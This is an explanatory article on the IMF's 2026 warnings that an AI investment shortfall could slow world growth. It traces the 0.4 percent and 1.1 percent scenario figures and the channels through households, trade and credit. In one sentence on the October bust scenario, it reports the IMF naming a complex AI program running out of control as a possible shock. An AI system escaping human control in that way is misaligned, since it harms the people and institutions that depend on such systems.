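# The IMF's January 2026 warning that an AI shortfall could slow the world economy

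## What Gourinchas said in January 2026

On 19 January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) raised its forecast for the world economy and attributed much of the increase to investment in artificial intelligence (AI). Its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, warned that share prices could fall if AI did not bring the productivity and profits that investors expected. The IMF cited its earlier calculation that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would leave world output in 2026 about 0.4 percent below the forecast.

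The IMF is a lending organisation with 191 member countries, as the Associated Press noted in *IMF upgrades outlook for surprisingly resilient world economy to 3.3% growth* (2026). Governments turn to it when they run short of foreign money. It also monitors its members' economies and publishes forecasts in the *World Economic Outlook* (WEO). Full editions come out each April and October, and shorter updates that cover fewer countries come out in January and July. The January 2026 document was one of these updates.

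Gourinchas joined the IMF in 2022 as chief economist, succeeding Gita Gopinath. The formal title is Economic Counsellor and Director of the Research Department. The chief economist oversees the forecasts and is one of the IMF's main voices on the world economy, as Shalal (2026) explained in *IMF appoints Silvana Tenreyro as chief economist, head of research*. The IMF announced on 1 May 2026 that Gourinchas would return to the University of California, Berkeley, according to Bloomberg Law's *IMF Top Economist Gourinchas to Step Down to Return to Academia* (2026), and he stepped down on 1 July. Six days later the IMF named as his successor Silvana Tenreyro, a professor at the London School of Economics who had helped to set British interest rates from 2017 to 2023. Her start date was 10 August, and the IMF's *Silvana Tenreyro* (2026), a staff profile from later that month, lists her in the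 post. The January warning therefore came from Gourinchas, and Tenreyro was in charge of research when the October 2026 WEO came out.

### Forecasts and scenarios

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) projected in its baseline, or central forecast, that the world economy would grow by 3.3 percent in 2026, the same pace as in 2025, and by 3.2 percent in 2027. The 2026 figure was 0.2 percentage points higher than the IMF had forecast in October 2025, and the United States and China accounted for most of the improvement.

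A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. If growth slips from 3.3 to 2.9 percent, it falls by 0.4 percentage points, but by about 12 percent relative to where it started. The distinction matters here because the IMF and the newspapers worded the 0.4 figure in several ways that do not mean the same thing.

The IMF's economists based their baseline forecast on government policies as they stood at the end of December 2025 and assumed those policies would be permanent, including an average US tariff of 18.5 percent on imports. Deniz Igan, a division chief in the research department, told reporters that the country teams had submitted their numbers at the end of December. The baseline therefore did not reflect events in January, including President Trump's threat on 17 January to impose new tariffs on European countries in a dispute over Greenland.

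In a downside scenario, economists assume that something bad happens, such as a fall in share prices, and use a model to estimate how much worse the outcome would be than the baseline. They are not predicting that the event will happen.

### The AI boom as it stood

By January 2026 companies were spending heavily on data centres, the specialised chips inside them and the electricity to run them. Gourinchas and Tobias Adrian, the IMF's financial counsellor, wrote in an IMF blog post that investment in information technology had reached its highest share of US output since 2001. In his spoken remarks the same day, Gourinchas made the stronger claim that it was at an all-time high. The IMF estimated that technology spending had added about 0.3 percentage points to annualised US growth over the first three quarters of 2025, a year in which the US economy grew by about 2.1 percent.

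Other countries benefited from the boom mainly through exports. Asian economies exported more semiconductors and other equipment, which offset weaker trade in other goods. The IMF also saw signs that technology investment was lifting activity in Spain and the United Kingdom on a smaller scale, though the euro area as a whole gained less.

Share prices had risen along with the spending. The IMF found that shares in seven large US companies (Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Tesla, Nvidia and Meta) were pulling further away from the rest of the market. All US listed shares were worth 226 percent of a year's US output, compared with 132 percent in 2001. Many of the companies investing were very profitable and had paid for much of the investment from earnings. Gourinchas told reporters that the investment companies were now announcing far exceeded their cash flow, so they would have to raise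 money from outside, some of it by borrowing.

In its baseline forecast, the IMF already expected the boom in technology spending to lose momentum in 2026, while still offsetting part of the weakness elsewhere. An AI shortfall, meaning less productivity or profit from AI than investors were counting on, would add to that slowdown.

### The announcements of 19 January

Gourinchas spoke in Brussels on the same day that the World Economic Forum opened in Davos, Switzerland. The National Bank of Belgium hosted the IMF's press conference, which BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, had listed for 10:30 a.m. local time, with reporters attending in person and online. Gourinchas sat with Igan and with Petya Koeva Brooks, the deputy director of research. His blog post with Adrian went up that morning, and the Financial Times reported on the warning the same day.

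The main source for what Gourinchas said in Brussels is the IMF's transcript, *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026). He began by saying that the world economy had absorbed the tariff increases of 2025 better than most people feared. He then turned to the risks, starting with AI. He said that growth depended on a few sectors and on one country in particular, and that borrowing was starting to replace earnings as a source of funds. He compared the situation with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and judged US shares to be less overvalued than they were then. He had already told Reuters three months earlier, in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2025), that the boom might end in a dot-com-style bust, though probably not one that would bring down the wider economy.

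Most of the reporters asked about Greenland, Venezuela, Iranian oil and the prospects of their own countries. Only Alessandra Migliaccio of Bloomberg News asked about an AI bubble and which signs of trouble the IMF was watching for. Gourinchas named rising debt, opaque financing arrangements and uncertainty about who would bear the losses if the market fell. He added that the IMF was also watching the labour market, because AI would change which workers employers wanted if it succeeded.

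Gourinchas also said that AI investment could push up inflation if it continued at its current pace, according to StratNews Global's *IMF Sees Steady Global Growth In 2026 Due To AI Boom*, which drew on Reuters copy. The IMF estimated that if companies adopted AI quickly and became more productive, world growth could be up to 0.3 percentage points higher in 2026 and between 0.1 and 0.8 points higher each year in the medium term.

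AI was one of several risks the IMF listed, and probably not the most pressing that day. Gourinchas called the threat of more tariffs and more geopolitical tension "a major risk". In October 2025, the IMF had modelled higher tariffs with some retaliation and disrupted supply chains, and estimated a loss of about 0.3 percent of world output in 2026, a little less than the AI figure. The Update also listed the risk that wars in the Middle East or Ukraine could escalate and damage shipping routes and energy supplies.

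Gourinchas was also worried about public debt. Several large economies owed a great deal, and if investors doubted that these countries could repay, interest rates could rise for everyone. He said that looser budgeting since the pandemic had raised public debt in advanced economies by 2 to 8 percent of output.

Central bank independence, the freedom of central banks to set interest rates without political pressure, had become a pressing issue because US authorities had opened an investigation into the chair of the Federal Reserve. In another scenario from October, the IMF estimated that world output in 2026 would be 0.3 percent lower if central banks, including the Federal Reserve, lost credibility, so that people expected more inflation and foreigners wanted fewer US assets. Independence is directly relevant to AI because Gourinchas and Adrian wanted central banks to cut rates fast if the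 AI boom collapsed.

### Where the "market correction" remark came from

Gourinchas's best-known sentence of the day is missing from the transcript. *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*, by the payments trade publication PYMNTS, quotes him as saying "There is a risk of a correction, a market correction," if the hoped-for gains in productivity and profitability do not arrive. He added that markets had not reached the "frothiness" of the dot-com years but that there was still cause for concern. PYMNTS placed these remarks in "a press briefing on the report". *IMF warns global economy could be shaken if AI boom falters* (Yoon, 2026), a summary of the Financial Times report for a Korean daily, also includes a remark by Gourinchas about a market correction.

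The transcript of the Brussels press conference does not support the obvious reading that it was this briefing. Gourinchas did talk about a possible market correction in Brussels, in his opening remarks and in his answer to Migliaccio, but he did not use that sentence or the word "frothiness". The line does not seem to have been edited out, since the transcript keeps his hesitations and false starts and matches a remark about tariffs that Argus Media (2026) quoted from the launch.

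Gourinchas's remark about a market correction was not exclusive to the Financial Times. *IMF lifts 2026 global growth forecast but flags AI, trade risks* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story published by the Inquirer, reports him telling "reporters" about a correction in nearly the same terms. AFP and Reuters also share other quotations that are missing from the transcript. For example, both quote him as saying that a US Supreme Court ruling against Trump's tariffs would "inject another dose of trade policy uncertainty" into the world economy, but the transcript doesn't mention the court.

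Most likely, Gourinchas held a separate briefing for reporters, perhaps before the Update came out, and the Financial Times, AFP and Reuters all drew on it. This is an inference. Neither agency story gives a date or place for such a briefing, and AFP's Washington dateline may only show where its reporter was. Gourinchas's meaning is clear, because he and Adrian made the same point in writing that day.

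Gourinchas named productivity and profitability together and did not say which he thought more likely to fall short. One could fall short without the other. For example, AI could make the companies that use it more productive while competition holds down the profits of the companies that build it, which would disappoint the builders' shareholders.

### What the 0.4 percent refers to

Several versions of the figure appeared within a day. *IMF*, Di Donfrancesco's article for the Italian daily Il Sole 24 Ore, stayed close to the Update, but Yoon's summary of the Financial Times changed the unit.

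| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| IMF, the Update | "global growth declines by 0.4 percent in 2026 relative to baseline" |
| IMF, the blog post | "reduces global growth by 0.4 percent relative to the baseline" |
| IMF, Gourinchas's spoken remarks | "could reduce global output by 0.4 percent in 2026" |
| Yoon, after the Financial Times | "drag down the global economy by 0.4 percentage points this year" |
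| Di Donfrancesco | "global growth loses 0.4 per cent in 2026" |

The IMF's written version cannot be right if read literally, because a growth rate of 3.3 percent that declines by 0.4 percent of itself becomes 3.29 percent, a change too small to measure. The IMF must have meant either that growth would be 0.4 percentage points lower or, as Gourinchas said aloud, that the level of output would be 0.4 percent lower. Both readings give growth of about 2.9 percent. In the second case, if the world produced 100 units in 2025, it would produce 103.3 in 2026 on the baseline, and 0.4 percent less than that is about 102.9.

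For a single year, the two sensible readings give the same result, so the press was right to write "percentage points". Over several years they would differ, because growth that is 0.4 points lower every year keeps widening the gap with the baseline, while a one-off loss leaves output 0.4 percent below it. The clearest wording is "output about 0.4 percent lower than forecast", which is the form Gourinchas used in speech.

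The world economy would still grow by 2.9 percent in this scenario, so it would be a slowdown rather than a world recession. The reduction in growth would be twice as large as the 0.2-point increase the IMF had made to its forecast that day.

The newspapers' short versions were also unclear about what the figure covers. In Yoon's, the loss follows from a decline in AI investment and a fall in technology shares. The IMF's scenario, taken from the October 2025 WEO, was a moderate correction in AI share prices as part of a general tightening of financial conditions, which made borrowing harder and more expensive across the economy. The 0.4 percent loss therefore comes partly from tighter credit. Gourinchas and Adrian wrote that losses could be larger if technology investment fell more sharply, if productivity also disappointed, or if share prices dropped further than the scenario assumed.

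The IMF offered the scenario only "as a reference" and called the effect on growth "highly uncertain", because it would depend heavily on how lenders and investors reacted. It attached no probability to the scenario, writing only that risks to the world economy as a whole were "tilted to the downside". That judgement covered tariffs, wars and public debt as well as AI.

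## The IMF's case that an AI setback would spread worldwide

Gourinchas and Adrian judged US shares to be only about half as overvalued in January 2026 as in the dot-com boom. They still expected that a fall would hurt people far from the technology industry, including in countries with hardly any AI companies. In their scenario, AI companies earn less than investors had hoped, and their share prices drop. Households that own shares cut their spending. Companies cancel data centres, and some equipment they have already bought stands idle or goes out of date. Factories in Asia lose orders for chips and servers. Lenders everywhere become more cautious, and poor countries pay more to borrow.

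Economists' estimates for several of these links suggest that cancelling data centres would reduce US output by less than the size of the spending implies, because so much of the equipment is imported. Asian exporters and American shareholders have more to lose.

### Earnings and share prices

Share prices can fall even if AI succeeds as a technology. They reflect the profits investors expect years ahead, so a company whose profits grow by 20 percent can lose value if investors expected 40 percent.

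In their IMF blog post, Gourinchas and Adrian described one way profits could disappoint even while customers kept buying. A company that buys processors spreads their cost over the years it expects them to last, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. Processors costing $10 billion reduce yearly profit by $2 billion if they last five years, and by about $3.3 billion if they last three. If better chips come out sooner than the company assumed, its profits shrink, and it also has to find money for replacements, probably borrowing much of it.

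A disappointment at a few companies would affect the whole market. Jason Furman (2026) calculated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that seven companies accounted for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US listed companies since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. An ordinary index fund holds large companies in proportion to their value, so anyone who owns one has a lot of money in AI, whether or not they chose to. The IMF also thought a sudden fall could spread from AI companies to other parts of the market.

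### What households would do

People tend to spend a little more when their shares rise in value and a little less when their shares fall, which economists call the wealth effect. Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a study for the French central bank, gave several reasons for it. Households whose shares have risen feel they have more to draw on in the long run, can borrow more easily, and have less need to save for emergencies. These effects reverse when prices fall. Household consumption makes up nearly 70 percent of US output, so even a small change in spending has a noticeable effect on growth. Adrian had already raised the point in October 2025, in the foreword to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR), its twice-yearly report on risks in financial markets.

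The size of the effect depends on how much the shares are worth relative to the economy. Suppose share prices fall by 20 percent from the levels the IMF gave, 132 percent of US output in 2001 and 226 percent in January 2026:

- In 2001 the loss would have been 20 percent of 132, or about 26 percent of GDP (a year's output).
- In 2026 it would be 20 percent of 226, or about 45 percent of GDP.

If people spend two cents less for every dollar they lose, spending falls by about 0.5 percent of GDP in the first case and 0.9 percent in the second. The same percentage fall in the market reduces spending 1.7 times as much in the second case only because the market is bigger relative to the economy.

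The 20 percent figure is an illustration, not the IMF's assumption, but it is hardly extreme. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta counted five falls of more than 25 percent in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since the mid-20th century. They estimated that falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent now would each cut consumption by a large amount by historical standards.

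The two-cent figure is much more open to dispute. Bivens used about the same figure in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. He imagined the market's price-earnings ratio, or share prices divided by yearly profits, falling from 40 to 30. Households would lose about $10 trillion and spend about $200 billion less, roughly 0.65 percent of GDP. His result is lower than the 0.9 percent above, even though he assumed a 25 percent fall, because he counted only households' wealth, not the whole market's.

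Estimates at the low end come from *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve research note by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025). They compared US consumption with income and wealth in quarterly data going back to 1964. They found that households spent 3.3 cents of each extra dollar of wealth before 2012 and 2.7 cents afterwards. When they separated the types of wealth, the figure was about 5 cents for housing but slightly above 1 cent for shares. They attributed the decline over time mainly to the fact that most of the gains in wealth since the 2008 financial crisis had gone to the fifth of households with the highest incomes, who spent 0.8 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else.

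In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn used an estimate of 2.7 cents per dollar of share wealth, which he attributed to Bigot and Espic. The consultancy Oxford Economics has the highest estimate, 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010, according to Ma (2025) in *It’s getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy*.

Foreigners held $19.9 trillion of US equities in June 2025, according to the US Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026). That was 18.3 percent of the total, up from 14.7 percent in 2015 and 11 percent in 2008. Foreigners would bear that share of the loss, which lowers the two-cent estimate for US spending from 0.9 to about 0.7 percent of GDP. The table applies the same adjustment to the other estimates.

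| Spending cut per dollar lost | Whose estimate | 2001 market, % of GDP | 2026 market, % of GDP | 2026 market, US-owned shares only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | Beach and colleagues, for shares | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 cents | Bivens | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2.7 cents | Econbrowser | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 cents | Oxford Economics, in Ma | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The adjustment is probably too small. The US Treasury counted fund shares and partnership stakes as equities, and its $109 trillion total is far larger than the listed market used in the IMF's ratio. If all the foreign holdings were listed shares, foreigners would own closer to 30 percent of the market, and the two-cent estimate would drop to about 0.6 percent of GDP.

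These researchers also disagree about whether the spending response has weakened over time, as Beach and colleagues found, or strengthened, as Mitra and Rapach found. This may be partly because they measured different things. Americans now hold more of their wealth in shares, so a 20 percent fall can cut total spending by more than it used to, even if each lost dollar cuts it by less. That difference doesn't explain the Oxford Economics figure, which is also per dollar. Since high-income households own so much of the stock market, the lower half of the range looks more likely for a fall centred on technology shares.

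Estimates for 2025 are just as far apart. Bigot and Espic found that rising household wealth accounted for about half of that year's 2.1 percent growth in US consumption, which works out at around 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth. INSEE (2026), the French statistics institute, put the boost from rising financial asset prices at 0.1 points. The first estimate covers household wealth more broadly, but that seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

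None of these figures is large enough to imply a US recession without the other links. Econbrowser noted that US consumption had grown by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the wealth effect alone would not turn growth negative. Chinn added that a disorderly fall would raise uncertainty, which itself depresses spending. The direct effect on the world economy is smaller still, because the United States produces about 15 percent of world output in the weights the IMF uses. A loss of 0.9 percent of US GDP is therefore only a little over 0.1 percent of world output. Most of a 0.4 percent loss in world output would have to come through investment, trade and credit.

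### Why a modest overvaluation could still do broad damage

Gourinchas gave three reasons for expecting broad damage in the IMF blog post and three in Brussels, and two of them are the same. One is the size of the market relative to output. The other is that many important AI companies are not listed on a stock exchange, and their borrowing could cause trouble that the dot-com bust did not. The third reason in the blog post is that a narrow group of technology shares had driven the market up. In the IMF transcript of the Brussels remarks, it is the growth in foreigners' holdings of US shares. Gourinchas and Adrian also discussed foreign owners in the blog post, but later and not as one of the three reasons.

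Modest overvaluation could still lead to a large loss, mainly because the stock market is now larger relative to GDP. Suppose that shares had to fall by 40 percent to reach a reasonable price in the dot-com era, and by 20 percent in 2026. The first fall would destroy wealth worth 53 percent of GDP and the second 45 percent, so halving the overvaluation would reduce the loss by only about a seventh. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it uses the market's size in 2001, after the dot-com peak, when the ratio of market value to GDP had already fallen.

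The argument from foreign ownership is weaker than the size of the losses suggests. Foreign investors would lose about $4 trillion in a 20 percent fall. If they also cut spending by two cents for each dollar lost, the total would be $80 billion, or about 0.1 percent of output outside the United States. The real figure is probably lower, because spending in other countries tends to respond less. Bigot and Espic reported that shares made up only 15 percent of French households' gross wealth in 2025, compared with nearly 40 percent in the United States, and that many of those shares were in unlisted businesses. INSEE considered the wealth effect in France negligible.

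The losses would also fall mostly on rich countries. Investors in advanced economies held $26.4 trillion of US securities of all kinds in June 2025, according to the US Treasury, while those in emerging economies held $4.7 trillion. An AI setback would affect poorer countries mainly through trade and borrowing costs.

### How much growth rested on AI investment

If investors lose confidence, companies find it harder to justify and pay for new data centres. In that case, the IMF expected sharp drops in technology investment and in other industries' spending on adopting AI. The economic effect would depend on how much growth the investment was producing.

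Fortune (2025) reported Furman's widely quoted calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. This is a gross figure, meaning it does not subtract what companies bought abroad. Furman warned against concluding that the economy would have stood still without the AI boom. He reasoned that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that extra growth in other industries might have made up about half of the difference.

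Imports matter because GDP measures what a country produces. If a US company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on servers from Asia, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $75 million for imports. US GDP rises by $25 million, and the other $75 million counts as exports for the countries that sold the servers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found this pattern in the US accounts for the first three quarters of 2025, when AI investment gave a very large boost to demand but a smaller one to GDP.

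In November 2026 Furman estimated the net effect with FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. The extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 percent of it, or about 1 percent of GDP, went on imports. The assumed import share was nearly 90 percent for computers but only about 10 percent for construction.

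On these assumptions, the data centre boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, and the rise in share prices that came with it had added about as much again. Together they had raised GDP by 0.6 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

The IMF's figure of 0.3 points for 2025 is a boost to the annualised growth rate over nine months, which amounts to about 0.2 percent of GDP, whereas Furman's 0.3 percent is the total gain after more than two years. The two estimates don't conflict much, and both are small compared with spending of roughly $840 billion a year.

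Furman's model shows the same effects in reverse, but faster, if the building stops and the share gains disappear. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. He cautioned that this was only one model. His estimate covers only the lost spending, because he left out any productivity gains from AI.

### Idle and obsolete equipment

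The IMF worried about both the demand lost when projects are cancelled and the capital wasted on finished data centres that nobody needs. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimated that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, with about two-thirds spent on computing equipment and the rest on land, buildings and power supply. A building can sit empty for some years and still be useful later, but chips lose value as better ones come out, whether or not anyone is using them.

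Van Nieuwerburgh expected US investment of about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the country spent on its railway, electrification or telecommunications booms. He listed obsolescence and uncertain resale values among the main risks to investors. AI campuses use far more power for their size than older data centres and need special cooling, so a buyer who wanted one for ordinary computing would probably pay much less than it cost to build.

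After a bust, workers and money would have to move to other industries, which takes time. Construction workers would find few openings at first. Furman reported that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power had fallen by 13 percent in a year after adjusting for costs, and factory construction by 22 percent. Some of that weakness may be a side effect of the boom, because strong AI demand leads the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher, which discourages other building. Lower rates would help other construction recover, though probably not as fast as data centre builders laid people off.

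### Lost exports from Asia

Much of the spending on AI goes to imports, which makes the US gain look small but is also a reason to expect a large loss elsewhere if that spending falls. If three-quarters of the extra spending goes abroad, as Furman assumed, cancelling $100 billion of data centre projects would cost foreign suppliers about $75 billion in sales and American suppliers $25 billion. His figure for the extra imports, one percent of GDP, came to roughly $340 billion a year by late 2026.

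Asian economies had come to rely heavily on this demand. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, said that South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, and Japan's about 20 percent higher. The export boom hid weak consumption and other weak sources of growth in the region. A drop in orders would therefore hit economies that had few other strong sources of growth.

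Suppliers also have few other buyers. Kurtenbach (2026) noted in the Associated Press report *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the United States and China accounted for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. If American companies cut back, suppliers could not easily sell the same goods in Europe or Latin America.

Falling prices would make this worse. *AI and the global economy*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, finds that the boom has had sizeable effects on countries' terms of trade (the price of their exports relative to their imports), and that these effects differ from country to country. A country that exports chips earns more for each one while they are scarce. In a bust, it would sell fewer chips at lower prices.

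Trade is probably the best-supported part of the IMF's case that an AI setback would spread beyond the US. It doesn't depend on assumptions about how people feel about their wealth, and the IMF kept it in October 2026, when its most pessimistic AI scenario combined falling US investment with weaker Asian exports. Export figures do overstate how much a country depends on AI, however, because Korean memory chips, for example, are made with imported machinery and materials, and a factory that loses orders also imports less.

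### Dearer borrowing for countries with little AI

Countries outside the chip trade gain little directly from the boom, but Gourinchas and Adrian expected a bust to hurt them. They would sell less to a weaker world economy, and their governments and companies would pay more for foreign loans. Investors who have lost money on technology shares often become less willing to hold other risky assets, including the bonds of poor countries. A government that replaces a $1 billion bond at 9 percent interest instead of 7 percent owes an extra $20 million a year.

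The IMF reported record sales of government bonds on international markets in January 2026 and said many governments with low credit ratings had better access to those markets. According to the IMF transcript, Igan told reporters in Brussels that the forecast for sub-Saharan Africa had improved partly because of cheaper foreign borrowing and high prices for gold, copper and coffee. She warned that a correction in global financial conditions would hurt these economies, some of which were also losing foreign aid.

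By October their position was worse. The war in Iran had raised energy prices, and Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reported that energy importers with little connection to AI, including many low-income countries, faced the hardest conditions. Growth had also become more concentrated, with 32 countries accounting for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in the IMF's April report, according to Kurtenbach. An AI setback would weaken the countries that were still growing well, and the rest could do little to make up for the lost growth.

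The least certain part of the argument is how much borrowing costs would rise, and the IMF gave no separate estimate for these countries in January. Some of the pressure might ease by itself, because the fast rate cuts that Gourinchas and Adrian wanted would make new loans cheaper for borrowers whom lenders still trusted. According to 凤凰网, the dollar also weakens in the IMF's pessimistic scenario from October, which would make existing dollar debts easier to repay. Governments that had to refinance in the first months, before lenders calmed down, would benefit least.

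## The case that the loss would be larger

In the IMF's October 2026 scenario for an AI bust, world output is 1.1 percent below the baseline by 2028, a larger loss than the 0.4 percent Gourinchas cited in January. Gita Gopinath, his predecessor as chief economist, estimated that a stock market crash on the dot-com scale would cost the United States about 2.5 percent of GDP through lost wealth alone.

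Neither figure is directly comparable with the one from January. The 1.1 percent probably builds up over about two years. Gopinath's estimate covers only the United States and assumes a much deeper fall in share prices.

### The IMF's three scenarios of October 2026

The IMF set out the scenarios in Box 1.2 of its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), a risk assessment of the baseline forecast. Deniz Igan of the IMF discussed them with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and Ge (2026) reported the main numbers in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*.

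In the most favourable scenario, companies adopt AI quickly. Total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by 0.8 percent worldwide over ten years, and two-thirds of the gain comes in the first five. World GDP is 0.6 percent above the baseline by 2029 and eventually almost 1 percent above. Inflation stays moderate because supply grows along with demand.

The IMF also modelled a boom that runs into shortages. Companies keep spending as much on AI as before, but Asian suppliers cannot make enough hardware, so prices jump and the productivity gains come late. World GDP is only 0.2 percent above the baseline by 2029. Expensive imports add 0.4 percentage points to US inflation by 2028, and the Federal Reserve raises its interest rate by about 0.7 points in response.

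In the bust scenario, AI fails to raise productivity on schedule and investors lower their expectations of technology profits. US share prices fall by 20 percent and borrowing becomes much harder. US investment drops, Asian exports suffer and the dollar weakens. By 2028, GDP is 1.8 percent below the baseline in the United States and 1.7 percent below it in Asia, compared with 1.1 percent for the world. According to 凤凰网, the IMF said investors could also lose confidence for other reasons, such as a complex AI program running out of control or someone using one for a devastating cyberattack. The IMF stressed that the bust was not a forecast and did not say which scenario was most likely.

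The risks look more lopsided than they did in January. In that month's IMF blog post, *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), Gourinchas and Adrian compared a possible gain of 0.3 percent in 2026 with the loss of 0.4 percent. In the October scenarios, the loss is almost twice the gain, even though the gain has an extra year to build up.

Most of the loss falls outside the United States. The US has a weight of about 15 percent in world output, so its loss of 1.8 percent accounts for less than 0.3 points of the 1.1-point global loss. The rest of the world must therefore lose almost 1 percent of its output on average, more in Asia and less elsewhere. Households in those countries own few US shares, so a loss that large suggests that the IMF's economists attribute much of the damage to trade and credit.

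The US loss is also more than twice what Furman's model gave for an end to the boom, which was roughly 0.75 percent of GDP over two years. Furman did not model a credit squeeze or lower productivity, so the two results may not conflict. They show how much of the IMF's loss depends on what lenders do and on whether AI makes companies more productive.

### How a technology slump would reach other markets

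Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director in the IMF's capital markets department, said at a press conference on 13 October that the first fall in share prices might stay within the technology sector (Ge, *IMF答一财*, 2026). Shares outside AI had had a mixed year, so investors had not obviously overpaid for them.

He was more worried about the second-round effects. Household spending and business investment had come to depend on AI shares, so a fall in their price would weaken the economy, and a weaker economy would lower the value of other companies. Investors were also unusually willing to take risks. If they all became cautious at once, they would sell risky assets and demand higher interest from companies, which would weaken the economy further.

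The IMF expected the steepest falls in the stock markets of rich Asian economies, which tend to move most when AI shares move worldwide. Markets in the euro area, the United Kingdom and most emerging economies follow AI shares less closely, and the link had weakened in most places during 2026. But investors in those economies had bought many more shares in large American AI companies since 2022, so they could lose money even if their own stock markets did not fall.

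Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, described a still worse possibility in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026). She wrote that in a severe scenario a correction could cascade through AI companies that borrow heavily and invest in one another, and that the losses would spread abroad through foreign owners. She did not estimate the size of the losses.

### Conflicting reports of the IMF's figure

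Journalists reported three different losses from the bust scenario:

- World GDP is 1.1 percent below the baseline by 2028, in Ge's interview with Igan.
- World growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower, in 凤凰网's summary of the Wall Street Journal.
- World GDP, investment and consumption are down by as much as 0.4, 1.3 and 0.6 points by 2028, in Ge's report of the press conference.

The 1.1 percent figure has the best support. Igan gave it herself and described it as the gap between world activity and the baseline in 2028. *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 中财网 on the day the WEO came out, also gives 1.1 percent for the world, along with 1.8 percent for the United States. The 1.1 percent is a loss in the level of GDP, not in one year's growth rate. The IMF titled its chart of the results "Impact of Scenarios on the Level of GDP".

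If the bust began in 2027 and the loss were spread evenly over two years, growth would be about 0.55 percentage points lower in each year. The world economy would slow sharply but still grow roughly 2.85 percent in 2027, instead of the 3.4 percent the IMF forecast.

The claim that growth in 2028 would be 1.3 points lower is hard to reconcile with output ending only 1.1 percent below the baseline. Output would have to be slightly above the baseline in 2027, which could happen if the boom lasted through that year and then collapsed. A simpler explanation is that someone mistook the investment figure, also 1.3, for the growth figure.

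The 0.4 figure is harder to explain. The world has no foreign trade, so its GDP is consumption, investment and government spending. Consumption makes up somewhat more than half of it and investment about a quarter. If consumption fell by 0.6 percent and investment by 1.3 percent, GDP would fall by nearly 0.7 percent, unless governments spent more. The three numbers may be peaks from different years, which would fit the words "as much as".

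Ge's figures may also cover only part of the scenario, since Ge attributed them to the unwinding of AI investment. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Furman put the extra US spending on AI at 1.3 percent of US GDP, which is about 0.2 percent of world output. If each dollar of lost wealth reduces spending by two cents, a 20 percent fall in share prices would subtract a little over 0.1 percent more. The two effects add up to about 0.3 percent, close to Ge's 0.4 percent. On this reading, tighter credit and disappointing productivity would account for more than half of the full 1.1 percent loss.

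### Gopinath's dot-com-sized crash

Gopinath made her estimate in an article for The Economist in October 2025. The Catalan newspaper Ara carried what appears to be the same text under the title *What if the AI bubble bursts*. In it, she calculates that a fall as deep as the dot-com crash would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. That sum is about 70 percent of US GDP in 2024 and several times what households lost in the early 2000s.

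She argues that American households had become more exposed to a fall in share prices by putting far more of their money into shares over about 15 years. Foreigners, especially Europeans, had done the same and had also gained from a strong dollar, a gain that can reverse. If US shares fell by 20 percent and the dollar by 10 percent, a European owner would lose 28 percent in euros. The weaker dollar in the IMF's scenario would help countries with dollar debts but hurt those with dollar savings.

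The depth of the dot-com crash depends on how one measures it. Econbrowser's *What If?*, a response to Gopinath's article, applied a 26 percent drop in market value to the roughly $51 trillion that US households held in shares and mutual funds in mid-2025, which gives a loss of about $13 trillion. For the same holdings to lose $20 trillion, prices would have to fall by 39 percent. Gopinath may have measured the crash from the market's highest point to its lowest, or counted more kinds of wealth.

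By May 2026 she had estimated that a shock like the dot-com bust would take roughly 2.5 percentage points off US GDP, according to Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026). "We're talking about a recession just purely coming from a wealth shock," she said.

The Economist calculated in *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, republished by the Australian site The Nightly, that a stock-market fall comparable to the dot-com bust would lower households' net worth by 8 percent and their spending by 1.6 percent of GDP. The magazine also expected a US recession, partly because the job market was already weak.

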